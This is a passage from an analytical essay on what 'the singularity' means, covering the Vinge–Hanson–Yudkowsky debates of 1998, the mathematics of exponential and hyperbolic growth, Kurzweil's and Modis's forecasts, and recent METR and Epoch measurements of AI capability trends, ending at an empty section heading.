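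By 2009 Sandberg had found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature: accelerating change, technology that improves technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, an inflexion point, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. He noted that few people, if any, find the last plausible. A singularity might also be local or global, and fast or slow, and writers differed over whether what mattered was a single event or a long process. Sandberg thought even Vinge's 1993 essay used several of the meanings, and reported that some critics wanted to drop the word altogether.

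Having nine meanings is less of a problem than it sounds, because some of them overlap. An intelligence explosion is a special case of technology improving technology, and superintelligence is what an intelligence explosion would produce. Sandberg reduced the list to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noting them first. His more serious complaint was that people conflate things that are likely, but not certain, to happen at the same time.

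### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky made a similar division, but he sorted arguments rather than meanings. His essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in 2007, gives each school a core claim and a stronger claim.

| School | Core claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
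| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | If technology can produce smarter minds, they can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels |

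Yudkowsky calls the schools logically distinct. He thinks that their core claims support one another while their stronger claims tend to conflict.

The core claims do seem to fit together. If technology is accelerating, people are likely to reach machine intelligence sooner, and smarter minds would presumably accelerate technology further. But technology could accelerate for a long time without improving on the brain, so the first claim does not imply the second. The third claim is conditional, because feedback can't start until technology can produce smarter minds. The Event Horizon school asserts that it soon will. Someone who accepts both the second and third claims can conclude that the feedback will begin, but neither claim is enough alone.

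To show the conflict, Yudkowsky imagines somebody who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The strong Event Horizon claim rules this out because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim rules it out because smarter minds would push progress above the old curve. These two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not work through that pair. Anyone who predicts a surge to superintelligence is predicting something about the period after smarter minds arrive, and the strong Event Horizon claim is that nobody can do this.

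The usual definition has a similar problem. It takes its exponential curve from the Accelerating Change school and its unimaginable future from the Event Horizon school. Anyone who trusts the curve beyond the special point already knows something about the future there, such as how powerful computers will be. A defender could answer that people may know how fast computers will be without being able to imagine life among them. This reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

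Yudkowsky also argued that a definition alone is not a thesis, because a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. He gave the example of defining the singularity as the inflexion point, when technology develops fastest, and asked what follows from this and why that moment should matter apart from the definition. His objection seems a little harsh, since people who expected a slowdown might well plan differently, but it is a useful test. Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would have consequences for the pace of progress, human control and the nature of the self, and people can dispute each of them.

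He named Vinge as the advocate of the Event Horizon school and called its thesis the original meaning of "singularity". The school's core claim is close to what Vinge wrote in 1993. Its stronger claim goes further than Vinge's 1998 restatement, although Vinge admitted then that he still intuitively favoured a strong version of unknowability.

Some later writers have said which meaning of "singularity" they intend. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, first explained what they were not claiming, then defended separate claims about whether people will create human-level AI before 2100, whether vastly superhuman AI would follow, and whether the result would be good or bad. Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people sometimes gather under the word. But Transpolitica's *What is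 the Singularity?* still combines several elements in its definition, the fourth of which is "inherent unpredictability."

A concept can be divided into kinds without being confused. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, those in which it also improves chip technology, and those in which it improves chip production as well. All three are feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI development, so "intelligence explosion" keeps one meaning. Two of the meanings given to "singularity", the inflexion point and the creation of a superhuman mind, have no comparable feature in common.

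### Vinge's restatement and Hanson's complaint

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge reduced his position to two points, which he repeated on the email list on 16 September:

1. People could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

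Vinge acknowledged to Sandberg that people could reasonably use "singularity" for other things, but said he limited his own use to one form of progress and its consequences. In the post to the list, he added that his two points did not determine what form the posthuman world would take. He liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

Hanson gave up the same morning, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, but by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them.

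The complaint that the claim tells people too little has some force, since calling superhuman intelligence "plausible" does not commit anyone to much. But Hanson's paraphrase leaves out most of the second point. Cheap fusion power would bring big changes that people could easily follow, as electricity would cost less, factories that use a lot of it would expand, and coal mines would close. Vinge was claiming that progress made by superhuman minds would be harder to follow than this. The main problem is that he did not say how much harder, or for whom, when most people already understand a microprocessor less well than their great-grandparents understood a steam engine.

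Hanson's other objection, that speed and timing are not part of the concept, is weaker. A definition of "earthquake" should not include the date of the next one. Because Vinge kept his dates separate from the definition, readers can reject them without rejecting the idea. The claims that we cannot foresee what follows the change and that the change will be almost instant need their own arguments, but someone might wrongly treat agreement on the two modest points as support for them.

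Vinge was also more forthcoming than Hanson suggested. In the same post, he ranked a very hard takeoff through large numbers of small networked devices as the most likely possibility. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines as a single superorganism. Vinge called it foolish to bet and gave few reasons for the order, but the list is specific enough to argue about, and his definition clearly excludes a future without a Singularity, which he ranked second.

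### Whether it has already happened

Vinge's definition also leaves unclear what counts as superhuman. Sullivan's post "Singularity: been there, done that" argued that companies are already superhuman. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. Its chief executive is an ordinary human, but makes decisions based on far more work than one mind could do. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments and beings were concerned, the Singularity had already happened or was under way.

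Vinge had heard a similar claim at an AI conference in 1982, when an audience member told him that the Metaman version of the Singularity had probably happened centuries ago. Vinge's taxonomy does not help much here, because he put a Singularity that nobody could recognise in the same category as one that never happens.

Good's requirement that an ultraintelligent machine surpass people in every intellectual activity gives a better answer. A company can design a larger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone, but it probably cannot write a much better sonnet than the best poet on its staff. Companies therefore do not qualify if the Singularity requires minds that are far better than people at everything, but they might if being far better at many things is enough.

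There will be borderline cases wherever one draws the line. They make it hard to date the Singularity exactly, but they matter less for the concept itself. People can tell that a man with no hair is bald without knowing where baldness begins. A mind that outperformed every scientist, novelist and general would be superhuman by any reasonable standard, and Vinge's main claims are about minds like that.

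### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky had already defended Vinge against an earlier form of Hanson's complaint. On 11 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge could not or would not defend his claims, Hanson said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis.

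Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, to be judged by how neat it was. Yudkowsky considered it a real event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. He thought people's conceptions of it mattered only so far as they described the event accurately, and his own question was about the Singularity on Earth, whether or not it matched Vinge's idea.

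A week later he put the same thought into a mock-biblical parable in which each profession sees the Singularity in its own terms. The mathematician finds that it breaks models, the nanotechnologist finds that it gives control over matter, and the economist finds that it will be rapid but knowable. Each of them knows only part of the truth about it.

This is partly right. Doctors studied AIDS before they knew that a virus caused it, and it would have been silly to make them wait for a good definition. But however poorly they described the disease, they could point to people who had it and ask what those people had in common. Nobody can point to a Singularity, so only the description can identify the event.

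A description can sometimes make it reasonable to search for something before anyone knows whether it exists. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Thirteen years later he attributed irregularities in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan but which does not exist. Both searches made sense because astronomers knew from the descriptions what would count as finding each planet.

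Vinge's first point is good enough to let people who disagree about nearly everything else investigate whether anyone could build a mind far more capable than a human one, and what such a mind might do. Yudkowsky's defence therefore works fairly well for the creation of superhuman intelligence, even though its boundary is vague, but less well for the full set of features. Yudkowsky wrote that his own version combined superhuman minds with an unknowable future, new fundamental rules and positive feedback. If superhuman minds appeared but could not improve on themselves, that would be Vinge's Singularity but not Yudkowsky's. Anyone who speaks of "Earth's Singularity" assumes that these features will arrive together, which Bostrom's question leaves open.

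Yudkowsky also conceded, in a passage Hanson quotes, that Vinge's paradigm, although correct, was "too abstract to be analyzed" for flaws, and that somebody had to supply a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. He offered his own model of a self-improving AI. Hanson objected that people would then spend their time on Yudkowsky's concept instead of Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied that a serious flaw in his version would probably be a flaw in any version.

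That is true of some objections. Evidence that large gains in intelligence are impossible, for instance, would count against every version. But Yudkowsky says in the same message that if the Singularity came from improving the human nervous system, his description of a self-improving AI and the conclusions he had drawn from it would be totally irrelevant. An objection to his account of how a program rewrites itself would then also be irrelevant to Vinge.

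## Why an exponential curve has no singular point

The usual definition of the singularity places it at a special point on an exponential curve, but an exponential curve has no special points. This problem does not depend on any view of machines or minds. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it equals 2^t after t years, which is 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty. The formula gives a finite number for every later date, whereas 1/x has no finite value at x = 0.

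### The moving knee

People who look at a graph of exponential growth usually see a "knee", a place where the curve seems to change from slow growth to fast. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph that covers ten years and is just tall enough for 1,024, the curve stays in the bottom eighth until year 7 and then rises steeply. On a graph of the same size that covers twenty years, the top stands for about a million, and the curve stays in the bottom eighth until year 17. At year 7, where the knee appeared on the first graph, the curve is now too close to the axis to see. The knee appears about three doublings before the right-hand edge, so its position depends on where the graph ends.

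Since 2^(t+s) = 2^s × 2^t, moving the curve s years to the left is the same as stretching it vertically by a factor of 2^s. A shift of three years, for example, is the same as a stretch by a factor of eight. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, the curve becomes a straight line with no knee.

People living through exponential growth, like people looking at its graph, see a flat past and a steep future at any date. In the example, the quantity grows by 512 in the tenth year, which is as much as it had reached in all the time before, and it doubles in the same way every other year. The feeling that a steep rise is about to begin is therefore no evidence of where on the curve they are.

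An exponential process can still pass a level that matters for reasons other than the shape of the curve. If water lilies double their area every day and cover a pond on day 30, that day matters because of the pond's size, and it would matter just as much if the lilies had spread at a steady pace. Vinge used the growth of computer hardware this way in 1993 to estimate when machines would match the brain.

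### Growth that does reach infinity

Some curves do have a singular point. Take the equation

dx/dt = k x^(1+a)

where x is the growing quantity, k sets the initial pace, and a measures how strongly growth feeds on size. If a is zero, x grows at the constant rate k, which is ordinary exponential growth. If a is above zero, the growth rate is k x^a, which rises as x rises. This is hyperbolic growth.

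To find out when it blows up, look at x^(−a), which shrinks as x grows. According to the equation it falls by the same amount, ak, every year. It starts at x0^(−a), where x0 is the initial size, so it reaches zero at

t* = 1/(a k x0^a)

and at that moment x is infinite. With x0 = 1, a = 1 and k = 0.02, the date is year 50. The table compares this case with steady growth of 2 per cent a year, which starts at almost exactly the same pace.

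| Year | Hyperbolic growth | Steady 2 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 2.10 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 2.38 |
| 49 | 50 | 2.64 |
| 50 | infinite | 2.69 |

The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The steadily growing quantity takes about 35 years for every doubling.

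Any positive value of a gives the curve a singular point. With a = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, its date moves from year 50 to year 500. A hyperbola with a small a looks almost like an exponential for a long time, so the two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in a short record.

No population or economy can become infinite, so the formula must fail by the date t* at the latest, and it does not predict what will happen instead. Physicists similarly take a singularity as a sign that a theory has broken down.

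### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known example of hyperbolic growth in human history comes from *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). The paper starts from the usual view that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. It suggests that among creatures that communicate, the growth rate might instead rise with the size of the population, because a larger number of them can form larger coalitions against nature.

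They tested this idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left before 2026.87. In the notation above, a is about 1.01, which is nearly the same as in the worked example. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was only about 7 per cent. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which happens to be a Friday, though the statistical error on the date was 5.5 years either way.

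The paper is partly a joke. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Running the formula backwards to a population of one, they found that Adam lived about 200 billion years ago, earlier than any estimate of the start of the universe. They concluded that the pessimists who feared famine were mistaken, because our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. But they also argued seriously for cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. Science News left out this condition in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

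The figures below compare the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Approximate actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The prediction was very accurate for more than thirty years. The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was above the curve. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

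The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than the total population did. The formula requires a rate of 0.99/τ, or about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the late 1960s, which pushed the population above the predicted total, and then fell to about 1.5 per cent by 1994 and 1 per cent by 2020. In 1994 the total still matched the formula, but it was growing at half the required rate.

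In *1960* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attributes the fit to a loop in which more people produce more technology, and more technology supports more people. The loop broke in the 1960s because richer societies could have fed more children but chose to have fewer. Even without this change, the formula would have failed before doomsday. A year and a half before that date, it requires the population to double in about nine months, which human pregnancy alone rules out.

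The curve fitted two thousand years of data to within 7 per cent, but it was little help in predicting the next sixty years. The data did not show that people would keep having more children as they grew richer.

### Kurzweil's date and Modis's ceilings

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the Singularity would occur in 2045. He claims that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, describes how he bases predictions for the rest of the century on how closely trends such as Moore's law follow an exponential curve.

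Kurzweil writes that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates stay finite, although extraordinarily large. For some trends, he thinks the growth rate is itself growing exponentially. If a growth rate of 2 per cent doubles every twenty years, the quantity grows much faster than an exponential but is still finite at every date. In the hyperbolic example, by contrast, the growth rate doubles each time the quantity doubles, so each doubling of the rate takes less time than the last.

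Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His date therefore depends on a threshold, and the choice of a billion seems arbitrary, since a thousand or a trillion would mark other years on the same curve.

Kurzweil's figures are easy to misread as implying a singularity. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, reports him as saying that progress on the scale of the whole twentieth century would take twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, then double in fourteen years and double again in seven. If each interval were half the one before, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in about 2028. But ordinary exponential growth gives similar numbers if each interval covers an equal portion of progress rather than a doubling. For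 example, if the pace of progress doubles every ten years, successive portions, each worth twenty years at the initial pace, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

The physicist Theodore Modis is Kurzweil's most persistent critic on the shape of the curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that exponentials do not exist in nature and that every apparent one is the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. The two curves are almost the same at first. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by p/(1 − p), which is 1 per cent when p is 0.01, about 15 per cent when p is 0.13 and 100 per cent at the halfway point.

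In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) agrees that an exponential has no knee, but he tries to give a meaning to Kurzweil's word, which he quotes as the stage at which growth "begins to appear explosive". He argues that a process below about 10 per cent of its ceiling is too small to affect society seriously, and that one above 13 per cent has visibly departed from an exponential curve. If technology is now at its knee, it will grow by perhaps seven to fourteen times its present level, which he does not find alarming.

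This calculation works only if the ceiling is already known, and the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about it. Modis's own chapter shows the problem. He fits one S-curve to world population since 1900 and finds it levelling off during this century. He fits another to the data since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1,750 billion people. (He also says this curve is 23 per cent complete, which cannot be right, since a population of six billion is about a third of 1 per cent of that ceiling.) In 2005 he forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would grow from 18 per cent of the population to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, but about two thirds of the world's population was online by 2024. His S-curve for American oil shows production winding down, but in 2018 shale drilling took annual output past its 1970 peak.

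Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will end in S-curves, but he expects this to happen after the Singularity. Until then, he expects a new S-curve to take over whenever an old one flattens. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves follows a larger one, which also has a ceiling. Both points could be true. Kurzweil and Modis differ over how high the final ceiling is, and it leaves room for superhuman minds only if it is above human ability.

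Modis is more convincing on the data. Kurzweil relied heavily on correlation coefficients, and Modis points out that two straight lines, one almost vertical and the other almost horizontal, correlate perfectly. Kurzweil had also called the growth of US gross domestic product exponential, but an S-curve fits it about three times better by a standard measure. An S-curve has one more adjustable parameter, so it should fit somewhat better, but probably not by that much.

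One of the central graphs in Kurzweil's book uses data that Modis had collected. Modis gathered lists of the most important events since the big bang, such as the first multicellular life, agriculture and the Internet, and grouped 302 entries into 28 milestones that get closer together towards the present. He openly acknowledges the data's weaknesses. One list came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment from the Internet.

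To turn the list into a curve, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap half as long therefore counts as bringing twice as much change. He found that the change per milestone grew roughly exponentially when plotted against the milestone's number in the sequence rather than its date. If the change multiplies by about 2.1 at each milestone, the gap shrinks by the same factor. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time, so the same change plotted against the date follows a hyperbola.

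The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year after that. An S-shaped process fitted the same data about as well and put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis also suggested that there might be no acceleration. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and somebody had told him, for example, that Facebook belonged on the list. Because of this bias, an observer in any century would see milestones clustered near their own time.

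### What the 1998 commentators said about shape

Several contributors to Hanson's discussion had already complained about the mathematics. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In the worked example, x grows at a rate of 0.02x². Subtracting a small resistance of 0.0002x³ slows growth by only 1 per cent at the start, when x is 1, but stops it completely when x reaches 100. With this term x never becomes infinite, yet nobody looking at the early data would have noticed it. Benford had in mind things like power failures, glitches and the resentment of the people left behind.

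Vinge wondered what form this resistance would take. He thought it might come from problems nobody had foreseen, and that some supposed barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. He disagreed only with Benford's view that the superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else, because he expected them to have their own infrastructure soon.

Alexander Chislenko made the shrewder point that people keep changing which curves they draw. They first plotted population, which followed a hyperbola for a while, and then energy consumption, but both slowed down. Next they plotted expansion into space, and they moved on to computer memory and speed before that expansion could slow down too. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak", and that all of history then looks like a preparation for that one explosion. He also recalled working out with his son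 when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Vinge accepted the observation but thought the hardware trend deserved more attention than the others, because powerful computers plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. This gave him an "external, objective excuse" for watching it. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on a connection between computing and minds that the hardware curve cannot establish.

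Peter McCluskey objected to the word "singularity". He thought the idea had usefully moved people from expecting progress in a straight line to expecting an S-curve, but that the word's mathematical associations then pushed the more apocalyptic among them towards a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of his term was the suggestion that something becomes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean", and he also denied meaning this in his replies to Benford and Broderick. He liked McCluskey's alternative but noted that it had religious associations.

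Vinge's 1993 phrase "exponential runaway" is therefore a loose description of very fast change. The mathematical objection refutes the usual definition but not Vinge's, which does not depend on a curve.

### What measurements of AI show

Since Vinge wrote, researchers have begun to plot the abilities of AI systems directly. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates these systems, publishes the best-known curve. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon might usually complete tasks that take an expert half an hour and usually fail those that take eight hours. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer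 can check the answers.

The doubling time of this horizon depends on the period and the set of tasks. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and a summary of it on the forum LessWrong, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
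| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

Later periods have shorter doubling times, which fits a hyperbola but would also fit a single speed-up in about 2024 followed by exponential growth at the new rate. In March 2025, METR compared curves using models released since 2019 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but most of the fast recent growth came after that test. METR also rejected an S-curve, because it had seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling, a problem Modis also had. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, argues that the faster pace is temporary because developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and cannot continue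 to do so once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

The measurements become less reliable at long horizons, where they would be most interesting. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

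The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. This is because, as in the argument about the knee, multiplying a whole exponential curve by a constant only shifts it in time. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check this.

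Success on real work has grown too, but from a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46 per cent in October. That implies a horizon of only a few hours on such work in October, although Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the two kinds of measurement is widening. METR made a similar distinction in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that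 some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Progress looks nearly linear on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one score. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 167 in September 2026, or roughly 14 points a year. This is compatible with METR's exponential. A sound's level rises by 10 decibels each time its power is multiplied by ten, so exponentially growing power appears as a steady rise in decibels. If each doubling of the time horizon is worth about the same number of points on Epoch's index, the two graphs show the same progress in different units. The choice of units determines whether people see a straight line or a steep curve, so neither shape can reveal a special moment.

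A change in the slope of the straight line would be more informative, and there are signs of one. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 by November 2026, above the earlier trend for its type of model. But this is one result, and older and newer scores may not be exactly comparable because Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

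METR found a larger change when it examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in the research. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before the change may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

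The data leave some doubt about what kind of change this was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. If the line bends once and then stays straight, the underlying ability is still growing exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. Evidence of a hyperbola would require further bends, each sooner than the last, and so far there has been time to observe only one.

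## Whether smarter minds would make progress run away

A new training method or a burst of spending can speed up progress once, but neither is a reason to expect further speedups. Vinge and Good expected them because they thought the minds doing the research would themselves be products of research, so each advance would help bring about the next. In 1998 Hanson wrote that a short illustration by Yudkowsky was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

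### Computers that design computers

Hanson quotes the illustration in a post of 18 September, part of the email exchange among Finney and colleagues. Computers double in speed about every two years while humans do the work. Suppose that computers with human abilities take over. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, their speed reaches infinity after four years, an example of hyperbolic growth.

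Yudkowsky replied that he meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He thought it implausible as a forecast, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still called it pessimistic, since its machines only get faster, never more intelligent.

The illustration assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson worked out what would happen otherwise, but the example is easy to generalise. If each doubling needs d times as much work as the one before, and the machines doing it are twice as fast, it takes d/2 times as long. The doublings then take 2, 2(d/2), 2(d/2)² years and so on, which add up to 4/(2 − d) years if d is below 2.

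| d | First four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | Infinite after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |

Every row has positive feedback. When d is 3, machines that never got faster would need 2, 6 and 18 years for the first three doublings, and the feedback cuts this to 2, 3 and 4.5. Progress is much faster than it would be without feedback, but it still slows down. Yudkowsky told Hanson that anyone who works with positive feedback knows that it tends to push things to "unreasonable" extremes. It often does, but here it does so only if d is below 2. The value of d can also change, so a process could begin as a runaway and stop being one when good ideas run short.

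### Whether each step gets harder

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson disputed the assumption that improving intelligence never gets harder. He agreed that if it didn't, an engineer who repeatedly redesigned itself to be 1 per cent smarter would see its intelligence explode. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra schooling eventually adds less and less to what a student can produce. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rate of increase stayed steady.

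These examples are good evidence that d is above 1, but a runaway only requires d to be below 2. The feedback in these examples is also rather weak, since a student who has learned calculus may find physics easier but does not have a faster brain.

Hanson's best example was chip design, where computers do help engineers design better computers. They had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks got harder as the engineers got better. Sullivan made the same observation on the email list. Engineers used each chip to design the next, and he doubted they could have built the current chips without the earlier ones. If the computers had been doing all the design work, a constant doubling time would mean d was exactly 2. Sullivan expected the next step to continue in the same way and saw no reason why it should be "explosive, as opposed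 to exponential".

Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence or speed is a one-time cut in the cost of some kinds of production, so output jumps once and then grows no faster than before. This is plainly right for a bakery that buys a faster oven, but less clear for a laboratory, because some of the improvements a laboratory produces may make the laboratory itself faster. The first jump could then lead to a second. If each jump leads to another at least as large, the process never dies out, and in Yudkowsky's example this happens when d is 2 or less. So Hanson's point about one-time gains is not really separate from his point about easy improvements.

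His third objection was that the number of people in chip research had grown for half a century without a matching cut in the doubling time. He did not expect doubling their number next year to halve it. This seems right, but adding researchers is different from making one researcher think faster. Ten people may duplicate one another's work or wait for a colleague to finish, and one person who thinks ten times as fast avoids both problems.

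Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. He argued that machine simulation would outpace human thought, as human thought had outpaced natural selection. In a post of 7 September, Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with processor speed, and thought that history contradicted it twice. Progress had become much faster over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster over a century without speeding up progress by much.

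The programmer Hal Finney replied that many things affect the rate of progress and that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference. Within a few decades, he thought, computers could have most of the world's brainpower. If they used it as well as people do, and it kept growing to thousands or millions of times the human total, the ability to solve problems might grow with it. Hanson answered that even this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. He was still conceding a lot, because world output has recently taken more than twenty years to double, and an economy that doubled every two years would fit a century of ordinary growth into about a decade.

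### Experiments, money and institutions

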